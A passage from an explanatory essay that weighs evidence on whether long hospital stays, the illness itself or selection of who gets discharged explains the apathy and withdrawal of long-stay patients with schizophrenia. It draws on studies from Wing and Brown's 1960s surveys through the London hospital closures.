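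The two results are compatible if a ward affects its patients early and their condition then stays about the same. For example, patients who used to talk for two hours a day might talk for only half an hour after a year on a ward with nobody to talk to and nothing to talk about. They could decline little further, so patients who had been there for three years would look much like those who had been there for twenty. On a livelier ward, patients might settle at an hour and a half. A study of length of stay would then find no effect on either ward, but a comparison of the two wards would find a large difference. This would be the rapid early decline that Wing could not rule out.

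### The surveys from 1962 to 1968

The researchers went back to Mapperley and Severalls in 1962 and to all three hospitals in 1964, and collected more data in January 1968. They interviewed every patient who was still there and repeated their social and behavioural measurements. *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964* (Wing, 1970) describes several precautions they took against seeing what they hoped to see. Usually a different nurse rated the patient each time, a different person counted her possessions, and the researchers did not look at their old notes before making new ones.

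He also set out what should happen if the theory was right:

- Flat emotion, poverty of speech and withdrawal should improve as surroundings improved, most often in the patients whose own surroundings had changed.
- Florid symptoms, such as delusions, should be less likely to improve.
- Attitudes to discharge should not change on balance.
- Any improvement should be independent of changes in the type or dose of phenothiazine.

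The first prediction is stronger than expecting patients in general to do better in a reformed hospital. New drugs, shorter admissions and more hopeful staff might have produced a general improvement during the 1960s. They would not so easily explain why one woman improved when her days became fuller while another in the same hospital, whose days stayed empty, did not.

Social conditions improved in all three hospitals. Carstairs wrote that some symptoms improved significantly in patients whose lives had become socially richer, and that neither their medication nor their original clinical state could explain the improvement. Their original state matters because people who are unusually ill on one occasion tend to be closer to average on the next, and the most withdrawn women had the most room to improve.

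The drug result matters because hospitals were prescribing phenothiazines widely at the time, and a superintendent keen on workshops and open doors might also have been keen on new drugs. A simple comparison of 1960 with 1964 could not have separated the effects of the drugs from those of the other changes. Because the researchers had recorded each woman's prescriptions, they could check whether improvement went with changes in her drugs or with changes in her life. The result does not mean that the drugs were useless, since a patient whose dose had stayed the same may have needed the drug to benefit from anything else.

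Carstairs considered another explanation, that patients improved because staff expected them to behave better. Harry Stack Sullivan, an American psychiatrist, had reported as early as 1930 that young patients with schizophrenia improved when their social environment changed, and many later programmes had claimed similar success. These programmes were so varied that some people suspected staff expectations were the only thing they had in common. Carstairs thought that such an effect might last for a short time but hardly for years. He may be right, but if staff went on expecting more of their patients for eight years, it is not obvious why the patients should stop responding. In any case, this would still be an effect of the hospital on the patient, by different means.

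A more serious worry is that nurses who believed in the reforms might have given better ratings after them. Using a different nurse each time removes the effect of one rater's habits, but would not correct for increased optimism among all the nurses. The researchers also knew which hospitals had changed.

Some patients may also have improved before their routine changed. A nurse with one workshop place to fill might offer it to a woman who had just begun to talk. When the researchers returned, she would have a fuller day and better speech, and the work would seem to have helped her. This is less of a problem where a whole hospital reformed its wards at once, because the change did not depend on each patient's progress. Only assigning patients to the new routine at random would have removed the problem.

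The loss of patients who left hospital between surveys is a smaller problem. They were probably among the most improved, so their absence is more likely to have hidden improvement than to have created a false impression of it. However, the findings apply only to the women who stayed, and a policy that helped them might have done more or less for those who went home.

### How much the hospital explained

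In the book's concluding chapter, *Institutionalism and schizophrenia*, Wing (1970) found it very difficult to resist the conclusion that a "substantial proportion, though by no means all" of the disability in long-stay patients with schizophrenia came from their environment. Yet Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, summarized the same follow-up as showing a weak causal relationship in some patients.

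The two summaries differ more in tone than in substance. An effect can be statistically significant but small, and a change that transforms a few patients may barely change the average. But a hospital that read "substantial" would expect much more from spending money on its wards than one that read "weak". Wing's wording seems somewhat strong for evidence from observing changes in three hospitals without random assignment.

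Wing's theory was more moderate than Barton's. He divided the impairments of long-stay patients into "premorbid" ones, which existed before the illness, and "primary" and "secondary" ones, terms psychiatrists still use for negative symptoms. He thought even primary impairments could vary with social influences, so a woman might lose her speech because of the illness and regain some of it on a better ward.

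On this view, no one can tell by examining a silent woman how much of her silence comes from the illness and how much from the ward. Wing also suggested that reform might have "a natural history and an end", so a hospital could not count on continued gains.

### A fourth hospital in 1990

Thirty years after the first survey, Curson and colleagues used the same instruments on the long-stay patients with schizophrenia in a fourth British mental hospital. They again found an association between social and clinical poverty, but it was much weaker than in 1960. Reluctance to leave was unrelated to length of stay. The severity of the patients' illness did not differ significantly from that in the earlier study.

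They also spent more time doing nothing than the patients at Hospital C had in 1960, and four-fifths of them did nothing for over five hours a day. This was despite the ratio of nurses to patients having greatly increased.

The people in the 1990 survey were not significantly more ill than the earlier patients as a group, which is difficult to explain if idleness makes patients withdrawn. In that case, they should have been at least as impoverished as the women at Hospital C, and more so than those at A and B. Other things had changed in the meantime, though, and better drugs or kinder staff may have offset some of the harm. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the two groups were equally ill.

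The illness might equally have caused the idleness. By 1990 British hospitals had been discharging long-stay patients for more than thirty years, and those who remained were probably the ones staff had found hardest to place. Some of them might have been idle for five hours a day wherever they lived. But Hospitals A and B had halved that figure with patients who were also severely ill, which suggests that the hospital of 1990 could have done better.

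### Could a single hospital hide the effect?

A weaker association could be expected in 1990 even if nothing about patients had changed, because correlations tend to be weaker when the things being compared vary less. Wing and Brown had chosen hospitals that differed, so their pooled data included women from some fairly free wards and some very strict ones. Curson and colleagues studied patients who shared a hospital, a management and probably much the same timetable. If every patient had exactly the same empty day, emptiness could not correlate with withdrawal, even if it were harming all of them.

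Statisticians call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation across a varied group and *u* is the spread of surroundings in the narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the varied one, then under simple assumptions the correlation in the narrower group will be

*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation across several hospitals is 0.5, and surroundings within one hospital vary half as much, the correlation within that hospital will be about 0.28. A researcher might well call this "much weaker", though an extra idle hour would have the same effect on each patient.

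This probably accounts for some of the decline, as four-fifths of the patients in 1990 fell on the same side of the five-hour mark. How much is hard to say, because studying a single hospital can also exaggerate the association. If staff put the most withdrawn patients on the barest wards, illness and surroundings will be correlated even if the wards do no harm. The weak association in 1990 is therefore a bigger problem for Wing and Brown's theory the more the wards in that hospital differed.

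Drug side effects could also have weakened the link between ward conditions and withdrawal. If doses in 1990 varied from patient to patient for reasons unrelated to the wards, they would have caused differences in withdrawal that no measure of the wards could predict.

Restriction of range is a less convincing explanation for the finding about discharge. Long-stay patients whose days are very similar may still have arrived anywhere from three to thirty years ago. If confinement slowly makes people indifferent to the outside, patients who had stayed longer should have been more reluctant to leave, but they weren't. Decades of discharges may have removed nearly everyone who wanted to go, whatever their length of stay. Newer patients may also have been reluctant from the start because they had already tried living outside and found it lonely or frightening. Or hospitals may have caused a gradual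 loss of interest when they kept people for life, but no longer did so once they were trying to move patients out.

*Institutionalisation and the Long-Term Course of Schizophrenia* soon grouped *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on* with two studies from the 1980s that had also questioned the concept. It called the timing ironic, since these doubts arose just as the closure of the hospitals was exposing the practices the concept described. The doubts could still be correct. A ward can be miserable to live in without causing its patients' symptoms, and the misery alone would be reason enough to change it.

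The obvious next step was to calculate the association separately within Hospitals A, B and C, using the 1960 data. If it was as weak within each hospital as in the 1990 study, most of the original association came from differences between hospitals, and the 1990 study had found nothing new. If it was strong within each hospital, either something had changed in thirty years or the fourth hospital was unusual. In *Comment on Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years On*, Wing (1992) welcomed the new survey and wrote that he and Brown wanted to reanalyze their data but would first have to rebuild the original database, which would take some time.

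## The case that illness or selection explains the syndrome

Even a rebuilt 1960 database would have left out the women who went home before the survey. Another invented example, which also counts the people who leave, shows how much difference such missing patients can make. Suppose a hospital admits 50 withdrawn patients and 50 active ones. Each year, 10% of the remaining withdrawn patients and 30% of the remaining active ones leave, and nobody's condition changes.

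| Years since admission | Withdrawn, still in hospital | Active, still in hospital | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 17 | 1 | 93% |

After five years, about 62 people have gone home. A third of them are withdrawn, compared with 78% of those still on the wards. A researcher who compared the two groups could easily mistake this difference for damage done by the hospital.

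Selection can also mislead people who blame the illness. Abrahamson (2023), in *Broken Promises in Long-term Psychiatric Care*, describes a visit by Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who named schizophrenia, to patients he had once lived among. They greeted him warmly, but he was sad that nothing could stop their disease. He had not seen those who were well enough to be on leave or to have gone home. His son Manfred, who later ran the same hospital, followed 208 patients from their first admissions. He found that a fifth had been stable for at least twenty years, and another 35% had only mild psychotic symptoms.

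There is some evidence that hospitals keep the more impaired patients. *Psychiatric morbidity of chronic institutionalized patients with schizophrenia*, an Egyptian study, found that severe illness strongly predicted a long stay. Severity could be partly a result of the stay, but the study also linked long hospitalization with falling ill young, which happens before the stay. *The thesis of institutionalism*, a Dutch paper, reverses Barton's theory and suggests that handicaps from before the illness predispose people to long stays. Liberakis's findings on intelligence and schooling in Newfoundland fit this fairly well.

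Yet staff do not always keep the sicker patients. *New chronic schizophrenic patients* compared recent long-stay inpatients with day patients, who went home at night, and found no significant difference in any clinical, demographic or social measure. Both groups had many negative symptoms, and most people in both said they would rather live outside hospital. Factors other than symptoms, such as a family's patience or a doctor's habits, may have determined who got a bed. So researchers can't assume that selection is strong in every hospital.

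### Patients who had left

The most direct test compares people who have left hospital with people who are still there. In *Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia*, Johnstone, Owens and colleagues (1981) traced 120 discharged patients with schizophrenia after five to nine years and compared their symptoms, behaviour, thinking and neurological condition with those of 510 inpatients from an earlier survey. After allowing for age and length of illness, they found no difference between the groups in negative symptoms, behaviour or "positive" symptoms such as voices and delusions. The inpatients did worse on cognitive tests, however.

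This result is hard to explain by either selection or Barton's theory. The discharged patients should have been less withdrawn from the start if hospitals release their livelier patients, and five to nine years away from the ward should have helped them further if its routine causes withdrawal. Yet they were no better off. Johnstone and colleagues concluded that the deficits of chronic schizophrenia belong to the disease and that any effects of the institution are "relatively small".

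However, life outside the hospital could have cancelled the advantages. *Schizophrenic Patients Discharged from Hospital* (Johnstone, Owens and colleagues, 1984) described how the same group was living. Only 18% of those interviewed had no significant symptoms and seemed to be managing satisfactorily, and more than half had definite psychotic features. Severe emotional, social and financial difficulties were common. Over a quarter had no contact with medical or social services, and another 38% saw only a community nurse or only their family doctor.

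A man who lives alone without work, money or visitors may have as little to do as a patient on a back ward. Barton suspected that pensioners living alone developed similar symptoms. If he was right, the two groups could have been equally withdrawn because both had too little to do. The comparison would then show that leaving hospital is not enough to help people, but not that their surroundings had no effect.

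The discharged patients had also been in hospital, so the study had no comparison group that had never been institutionalized. If most of the harm happens early in a stay and lasts, both groups would have it, and comparing them could not detect it. Negative symptoms that appear before a first admission show that the illness alone can cause withdrawal, but they do not rule out an additional effect of hospital.

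The adjustment for length of illness may also have hidden some harm. Suppose each year in hospital adds one point to a patient's withdrawal score and illness adds nothing. If inpatients have on average been ill for 30 years and in hospital for 28, and discharged patients have been ill for 15 and in hospital for 3, the hospital has caused a gap of 25 points. But if each extra year of illness among the inpatients also means an extra year in hospital, their scores rise by one point per year of illness. An adjustment based on that rise would attribute 15 of the 25 points to the illness. This is probably not a large problem, because neither Wing's London study nor Tan's Malaysian one found that patients who had stayed longer were more severely affected.

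The follow-up also missed many patients. The researchers traced 105 of the 120 who had been discharged, but 11 had died, leaving at most 94 to examine. The 1984 report covers the 66 who were living in the United Kingdom, out of hospital and willing to be seen. Some of the missing had perhaps done well and moved away, while others had gone back to hospital, so it is hard to tell whether their absence made the group look better or worse.

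None of the 66 wanted to return to hospital, which would be surprising if they had become dependent on it. But the patients most attached to the hospital may never have left. The 1981 comparison did not test Wing's central claim either, because it covered symptoms and behaviour but not attitudes to leaving.

### Katona's objections

In a letter published in 1982, Katona, a doctor at Fulbourn Hospital in Cambridge, questioned the comparison without defending Barton. He doubted the Northwick Park group's wider hypothesis that structural brain changes cause the "defect state" of schizophrenia, meaning the lasting impairments of chronic patients.

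His first objection was that nurses had rated the inpatients' behaviour, while relatives had rated the discharged patients'. A nurse may think a man sociable because he talks more than anyone else on the ward, while his mother compares him with how he was at eighteen. If relatives rate more harshly, the discharged patients could have behaved better than the inpatients without receiving better ratings.

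Johnstone and colleagues replied that the interviewers had completed the behaviour schedule themselves, using information from whoever regularly looked after the patient. They thought this made the two sets of ratings as comparable as possible. This would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because an interviewer still depends on what the mother or nurse thinks worth mentioning. The objection is weaker against the finding on negative symptoms, since the researchers also assessed each patient's mental state.

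Katona also pointed out that cognitive deficits, negative symptoms and neurological abnormalities were much more clearly correlated in the inpatients. The correlation between negative symptoms and cognitive deficits, for example, was significant at the 0.001 level among the inpatients but only at the 0.05 level among the discharged patients. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 would pass the 0.001 level in a sample of 510, but in a sample of 66 or 120 it would pass the 0.05 level and not the 0.001 level. The link could therefore have been equally strong in both groups.

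Katona's best point was about the cognitive tests, on which the discharged patients did much better even after the adjustments. He suggested that the inpatients showed the full range of disabilities because they were the ones "too disabled to have achieved discharge". This selection argument is quite persuasive for cognition, but it does not explain why the discharged patients had no advantage in negative symptoms.

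Johnstone and colleagues answered that the discharged patients must once have been doing better than those who stayed, because they had been fit to leave, and had since lost every advantage except the cognitive one. That would mean they had declined outside hospital, which counts against the view that the ward causes decline. But Johnstone and colleagues inferred this earlier advantage from the discharge itself. If staff had chosen whom to discharge mainly by how well they could think and plan, the two groups might have had similar negative symptoms all along, and the discharged patients need not have declined.

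In a separate reply, Tim Crow, a member of the group, listed ten brain imaging studies. Intellectual impairment, negative symptoms and poor response to treatment were each associated with structural abnormalities in at least two of them, while positive symptoms were not associated with abnormalities in any. This gives the illness explanation some support, since a dull ward is unlikely to enlarge the spaces in the brain. However, Crow included only studies that found a link between abnormalities and some feature of the patients' condition, so his list can't show how many others had looked for such links and found none.

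### Other diagnoses and other hospitals

Studying patients with a different illness is another way to separate the effect of the hospital from that of schizophrenia. If ward routine alone causes apathy, it should do so in anyone who lives there long enough.

Mathai and Gopinath (1986), in *Deficits of Chronic Schizophrenia in Relation to Long-Term Hospitalisation*, examined 80 patients in India with chronic schizophrenia and 16 with manic-depressive psychosis, a severe mood disorder. They included outpatients, day-care patients, and long-stay inpatients in two mental hospitals with different social conditions. The design therefore combined Johnstone's comparison with one similar to Wing and Brown's. The patients' deficits were not significantly related to how long they had been in hospital, and Mathai and Gopinath concluded that long-term hospital care had little effect on the deficits of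 schizophrenia.

The study was too small to support that conclusion firmly. If the 80 patients with schizophrenia were split evenly into four groups, each had 20 people. With groups of that size, researchers have a good chance of detecting only large differences, of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more. They could have missed a hospital's effect even if it made patients noticeably more withdrawn.

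Deficits were also unrelated to how long the patients had been ill. If the lack of a link with years in hospital ruled out the hospital as a cause, this result would seem to rule out the illness too. More plausibly, neither kind of harm builds up steadily over the years. Schizophrenia and a bad ward may both do most of their damage early, after which the damage levels off.

*Institutionalisation and the Outcome of Functional Psychoses* (Johnstone, Owens and two colleagues, 1985) compared diagnoses more closely. Inpatients with manic-depressive illness were as cognitively impaired as those with schizophrenia, but the two groups differed in their negative features.

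Ward routine alone can't easily explain the difference in negative features, because a shared routine should have affected both groups in the same way. The difference fits the view that these features belong mainly to the illness. Wing and Brown could reply that patients with schizophrenia are more sensitive to bare surroundings, so the same ward does them more harm. But then patients with schizophrenia who had left should have been better off than those who stayed, and in 1981 they weren't. Anyone who still considers the hospital a main cause must therefore make another assumption, such as that conditions outside were equally bare.

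Cognition followed the opposite pattern, with inpatients doing worse than discharged patients whatever their diagnosis. Hospital life might dull thinking regardless of illness. Selection would produce the same result, because a patient who cannot manage money or remember a bus route is hard to discharge whether he has schizophrenia or manic-depressive illness. Long courses of drugs or other treatments are another possible cause, as both diagnostic groups may have received them.

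| Finding | Hospital as the cause | Illness as the cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients and discharged patients have similar negative symptoms | Unexpected, unless life outside was as empty | Expected | Unexpected, unless those who left later got worse |
| Inpatients do worse on cognitive tests | Possible | Possible, if their illness was more severe | Expected |
| Inpatients with different illnesses differ in negative features | Unexpected, unless one group is more sensitive | Expected | Possible, if staff discharge each group on different grounds |
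| Inpatients with different illnesses are equally impaired on cognitive tests | Possible | Possible, if both illnesses impair thinking | Expected, if poor thinking prevents discharge |

In their reply to Katona, Johnstone and colleagues listed three explanations for the inpatients' low cognitive scores. The scores might have been low before the patients fell ill, the illness might have lowered them early and so prevented discharge, or institutional care might have lowered them later. School or army test results from before the illness could show whether the scores were already low. Testing patients at admission and again years later could help separate the other two explanations. Even if hospital care did lower the scores, poor test scores are a different problem from apathy, and neither Barton nor Wing defined the syndrome by test scores.

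Neither side can use a more recent comparison until someone resolves a contradiction in its summary. *Negative symptoms and functioning in institutionalized versus outpatient schizophrenic patients* (Abo El Ella, Zaki and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 inpatients with 20 outpatients in Egypt. The results appear to show worse negative symptoms in the inpatients and worse general functioning in the outpatients, but the conclusion reverses both findings and cites institutionalization as the cause.

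### The case notes at Goodmayes

None of these comparisons shows what patients were like before the hospital had time to change them. Abrahamson, a consultant psychiatrist at Goodmayes Hospital in Essex from the early 1970s, had records going back to admission. He and a colleague studied 491 long-stay patients, half of whom had been there for at least twenty years and a third for forty or more. They first assumed that steadily worsening institutionalization was the main cause of the patients' condition. After getting to know many of the patients and reading their notes year by year, they found that the patients were strikingly similar to how they had been on admission.

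This bears on the rapid early decline that Wing could not rule out. If a man was as silent in 1975 as on the day he arrived in 1940, he cannot have become much more silent in his first year. But patients usually enter hospital at their worst, and acute episodes often pass. A man who arrived mute and was still mute decades later might have recovered elsewhere, so the hospital could still be partly responsible for his unchanged condition. Old case notes are also a rough measure, since a doctor in 1940 and a nurse in 1970 might have meant different things by "solitary".

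Abrahamson thought that these patients' long stable periods made rehabilitation possible, so he did not conclude that they had to stay in hospital. His earlier article, *Institutionalisation and the Long-Term Course of Schizophrenia*, also argued that studying the illness over many years confirmed that institutionalization was a valid concept. These views are compatible if the hospital's main effect was to keep people whose illness no longer required them to be there. Such patients have lost decades of ordinary life even if their symptoms are no worse.

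Abrahamson (2015), in *Deinstitutionalization*, challenges Wing more strongly with his account of why patients did not want to leave. Most surveys asked a few brief questions and concluded that long-stay patients were indifferent or opposed to leaving. At Goodmayes, nearly half of the patients thought they would be homeless unless they could rent somewhere or go back to their families, and a third thought they would have no money without a job. Abrahamson attributes their reluctance to this lack of information and to worries about coping, rather than to a gradual loss of interest in the outside world.

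Ignorance could also explain why reluctance to leave increased with length of stay in Wing's studies. Someone admitted to an English hospital in 1935 had never lived under the post-war welfare state and might well think that leaving without a job meant destitution. A patient admitted in 1955 would be more likely to know about benefits. The hospital would still be partly responsible for the first patient's ignorance, since it had cut him off from news of these changes. But he would need somebody to explain his options, perhaps several times, which may not help a patient who has lost all interest in the outside. Researchers could test the two accounts by giving a random half of reluctant patients good information and a visit to a real flat, then asking all of them again whether they want to leave.

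Abrahamson also doubted that long-stay patients were as isolated as they looked. He and his colleagues asked patients at Goodmayes about the people they knew. The patients named ten to twelve people on average, though some named four or fewer and others 25 or more. About a third of these contacts were friends rather than acquaintances. Patients were more likely to trust and confide in people from other wards, whom they had presumably chosen, than in people from their own. They named almost no one outside the hospital except relatives and former patients or staff.

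These figures are very different from Tan's finding that all 100 of his patients had lost their friends. The hospitals may have differed, or Tan may have been asking about friends from before admission. In either case, a man who sits silently on his own ward but visits a friend on another is less withdrawn than his nurse would rate him. This is also a problem for the illness explanation, because a man with marked asociality should have little wish to visit anyone. Some of what researchers recorded as withdrawal may have been dislike of the people around the patient.

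### Withdrawal as a way of coping

In 1989 the American psychiatrist John Strauss and his colleagues proposed that some negative symptoms are coping responses. (He is not the Strauss of the recent study of deprived neighbourhoods.) A woman who hears voices that get worse in company might avoid people to quieten the voices. A man who has lost four jobs might stop applying because he cannot face losing a fifth. Both would score as withdrawn or unmotivated, even though they were trying to avoid distress.

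If this is right, the choice between illness and institution is too simple. The voices come from the illness, but the withdrawal depends on what the woman is trying to avoid, and she might avoid it in hospital or at home. That would fit Johnstone's finding that inpatients and discharged patients had similar negative symptoms. Surroundings would also matter, though not quite as Wing and Brown supposed. A patient who has withdrawn to protect herself might get worse on a busier ward and improve only when she has company she can leave when she likes.

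The proposal is difficult to test because, after the fact, an observer can describe almost any withdrawal as coping. It is also hard to reconcile with negative symptoms that appear before psychosis, since nobody can withdraw to escape voices that have not begun. A person might, however, be coping with earlier, subtler changes in thinking. Researchers could test the proposal by asking patients several times a day where they are, who is with them and how strong their symptoms feel. If the woman is coping, her voices should get louder before she leaves the room and quieter afterwards. If she has lost the drive to be with people, her departures should have little to do with the voices.

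## What happened when routines changed or hospitals closed

Experiments that change a patient's routine can test the effect of surroundings better than comparisons between inpatients and discharged patients, because the people compared may have differed since childhood. If a hospital gives a patient work for a month and then takes it away, his schooling, diagnosis and earlier character stay the same, so a sharp change in what he does probably comes from the work. Researchers still need to follow similar people whose routine does not change, since some patients improve with time or because somebody is paying attention to them.

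A successful experiment can show how much of a patient's apathy depends on their present surroundings, but not how the apathy began. Similarly, the fact that physiotherapy helps people walk after a stroke does not mean that a lack of physiotherapy caused the stroke.

### Work under encouragement

Wing began with *Pilot Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Long-hospitalized Male Schizophrenic Patients* (1960), a trial of rehabilitation for men who had spent years in hospital. A year later he and Rudolf Freudenberg, the superintendent of Netherne, published an experiment that examined only how staff supervise hospital work.

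*The Response of Severely Ill Chronic Schizophrenic Patients to Social Stimulation* (1961) describes 22 severely ill long-stay men who worked in a hospital workshop for 16 weeks. They did the simple task of folding sleeves under two nurses, who encouraged them in some periods and supervised passively in others, so the men served as their own comparison group. Their output rose sharply whenever the encouragement began and fell sharply whenever it stopped.

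Selection can't explain this, because the same men were in the workshop throughout. Gradual recovery can't either, because the improvement it produced would not come and go with the nurses' behaviour.

Under passive supervision, half of the men did over 90% of the work, and only they improved with practice. But they contributed just 40% of the extra output when the men were encouraged. If the whole group had folded 100 sleeves an hour without encouragement and 150 with it, the more productive half would have gone from about 90 to 110, and the others from about 10 to 40. The men who looked least capable had therefore been working furthest below their ability, at least the seven of them who responded strongly.

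Immobility, mannerisms and restlessness also decreased in the workshop when the nurses were encouraging. An observer might have taken all of these for fixed signs of illness. But the men's behaviour on the ward did not change. They all lived in one villa where care was already good, which may have left less room for improvement.

The experiment shows that the men could do more than they usually did. But they stopped when the nurses stopped encouraging them, so it is not evidence that they recovered any initiative. Healthy workers also slow down when the foreman leaves, but their output doesn't usually fall to almost nothing.

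### Changing the whole ward

The American psychologists Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz published the results of a much longer test in 1977. They divided 84 patients into three matched groups of 28. The patients had severe, chronic mental illness and had spent an average of about 17 years in hospital.

One group went to a "social learning" unit, where patients earned tokens for things like dressing properly, making their beds and talking to other people, and exchanged the tokens for meals and privileges. A second group went to a "milieu" unit, where staff treated patients as responsible adults and expected them to make decisions together. The same staff worked on both units and kept patients occupied for most of the day. The third group received ordinary custodial care in a state hospital.

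More than nine in ten of the social learning patients left hospital and stayed out for at least three months, compared with about seven in ten of the milieu patients and fewer than half of those in custodial care. Most of those who left went to boarding homes or other supervised places, and only about one in ten of the social learning group came to live independently.

Patients on both active units had busy days, so activity alone does not explain why the social learning group did better. Staff on the social learning unit rewarded patients for managing on their own, the reverse of the pattern Baltes saw in nursing homes. The result supports the view that staff responses can maintain or reduce dependence. The comparison with custodial care is harder to interpret because staff took most patients on the two active units off their drugs, while everyone in the custodial group was taking them by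 the end. Less sedation could have made patients livelier regardless of the program.

Less rigorous studies also reported high rates of discharge. *A Rehabilitation Program for ‘Hopeless’ Schizophrenics* describes a 160-bed custodial unit for men that began active treatment in 1970. Staff viewed schizophrenia as a social breakdown syndrome, as Gruenberg might have, and acted as teachers and role models. The unit released 21% of its patients, almost three times the expected rate. In *A Behavioral Program for the Treatment of Chronic Patients*, patients who had responded little to a therapeutic community (similar to a milieu unit) entered a token programme combined with drug treatment. The programme admitted 105 people in nine months and discharged 79. A year later, 62 of those discharged were still living outside the hospital and had not been readmitted.

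Discharge is a poor measure of recovery, though, because staff decide who is ready. Those who believe in a new programme may send home patients they would previously have kept. Smyer, Siegler and Gatz, in *Learning to Live in a Therapeutic Community*, followed 52 elderly patients who moved to a new ward that was supposed to judge them by what they achieved. Nine months later, staff opinions of the patients' personalities, rather than whether patients had met the behavioural goals, accounted for who had succeeded. Paul and Lentz had a better safeguard because trained observers recorded what their patients did.

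### Choice in nursing homes

A similar test is possible in nursing homes, where most residents do not have schizophrenia. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin proposed that many residents were debilitated partly because they had almost no decisions to make. If so, letting them make some decisions might reverse the decline.

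Researchers chose two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor a different treatment. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could each have a plant to look after and choose which night to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents. Nurses watered these residents' plants, and the staff chose their film night.

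Three weeks later, the ratings showed overall improvement in 93% of the fourth-floor group and 21% of the second-floor group. This is a very large effect for an intervention that consisted of a speech, a plant and a film. The result is based on 45 residents, with 51% non-response, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*.

The study randomized two floors rather than 45 individual people. An unpleasant nurse, a quarrel or an outbreak of flu on the second floor would have affected everyone there and looked like an effect of having less choice. The study also had no comparison floor that heard neither speech. Most of the second-floor group got worse in those three weeks, so being told that the staff were in charge may have caused some of the difference between the floors. If so, the study would still show that people respond to how much responsibility they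 have, but not that more choice reverses decline.

Langer and Rodin followed up after 18 months and reported that the benefits had lasted. Seven of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. They first reported this difference as statistically significant, but after a 1978 correction to the test result, it no longer met the usual standard. A simple calculation from the death counts agrees, since a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the treatment made no difference. Even that figure doesn't account for the problem of having only two floors.

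The study remained famous despite the correction. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) called it a standard topic in introductory psychology courses and reported that fewer of the residents with plants and choices had died. The count is correct, but it is weak evidence that plants or choices kept anyone alive.

Later work was less encouraging. In 1976 Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents controlled when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew in advance when to expect them, some received them unannounced, and some had none. Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the rest, but those with control did no better than those who only knew when to expect them, so predictability may matter as much as choice. In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that the residents who had benefited declined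 after the visits ended, while the others did not. As in Wing and Freudenberg's workshop, the gains lasted only as long as the new arrangement did, and here ending it may have left people worse off.

*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* tested the same idea in two groups of 14 people. The experimental group received real opportunities for control as well as a message about it. The study measured residents' sense of competence and self-esteem. Both are worth improving, but a resident can feel more competent without starting anything new, and groups this small can detect only a large effect.

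### Men who left in the 1950s

Discharge changes far more of a person's life than a new ward programme does. Brown, Carstairs and Topping (1958), in *Post-Hospital Adjustment of Chronic Mental Patients*, traced 229 men who had left seven London hospitals after at least two years as inpatients. Just over two-thirds stayed out for a year, and the length of their hospital stay made no difference to this. Among the men with schizophrenia, those with the longest stays were slightly better adjusted. Like Tan's results, this is evidence against the idea that damage builds up year by year.

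These men were not a random sample. The yearly chance of discharge fell from about 1 in 12 in the third year of a stay to 1 in 100 after ten years. A man who got out after fifteen years was very unusual, and he may have been livelier than the other patients all along. His success is therefore weak evidence of what fifteen years had done to them.

Work had the strongest link with staying out of hospital. Of the 92 men who worked for at least six months in their first year, only three went back, compared with 52 of the 96 who worked for less than a month or not at all. Part of this gap comes from how work was measured, because a man who returned to hospital after two months could not have worked for six.

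Where the men lived mattered too. Brown, in *Experiences of Discharged Chronic Schizophrenic Patients in Various Types of Living Group*, gives figures for 155 of those with schizophrenia:

| Lived with or in | Men | Back in hospital within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lodgings | 18 | 0% |
| Siblings or other relatives | 24 | 17% |
| Parents | 86 | 36% |
| Wife | 14 | 50% |
| Hostel | 13 | 54% |

Sicker men might have gone to their parents because nobody else would take them. Brown checked this by comparing men discharged in the same condition. Among those rated partly improved, 30% of those living with parents returned to hospital, compared with 7% of those living with siblings or in lodgings. The clinical ratings were rough, so differences in how ill the men were could still explain some of the gap.

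Most of the lodgers had little to do with anyone else in the house. Their success is hard to reconcile with Barton's idea that loss of contact is one of the main causes of harm. Perhaps a landlady who asks only for the rent is easier to live with than an anxious family. Brown and colleagues noticed that some mothers tolerated or even encouraged childlike dependence in their sons, especially when the sons had no jobs, so a man could apparently leave the hospital and be dependent in the same way at home.

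### The London closures

When a hospital closes, all of its patients have to leave, including those whom staff would not have chosen to discharge. The Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) used this to study discharge at Friern and Claybury, two large hospitals in north London. It interviewed every patient without dementia who had been there for over a year, then compared those who left with patients still on the wards a year later.

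Patients who had left had more varied social networks and more autonomy, and they strongly preferred their new homes. Their symptoms and social behaviour were much the same as those of patients who stayed, they were no more likely to die, and very few became homeless. In 2000 Julian Leff and Noam Trieman reported on the patients after five years outside. Their symptoms had still not changed, but they had gained friends and become better at domestic tasks and at getting about in the community. Patients have little chance to use these skills on a ward, so the improvement is some evidence that they had lost them through disuse.

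The hospitals emptied over several years, and staff tended to resettle the more able patients first. *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital* reports a closer comparison using a third closing hospital, Cane Hill in south London. The researchers identified 73 Cane Hill patients, of whom 13 died before the follow-up, and compared the remaining 60 with 131 patients who stayed at Friern and Claybury. They matched the groups on age, sex and disturbed behaviour because the local health authorities would not accept random assignment. The patients had spent an average of about 30 years in hospital, and over nine in ten had schizophrenia.

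After a year, the discharged patients and those who stayed in hospital did not differ in the severity or pattern of their symptoms, and neither group's symptoms had changed. Their behaviour was also similar, except that the discharged patients were less likely to act on bizarre ideas. Both groups had more friends and people they could confide in. The gain was larger among the discharged patients, but not significantly, so the study does not show that leaving hospital caused the gain.

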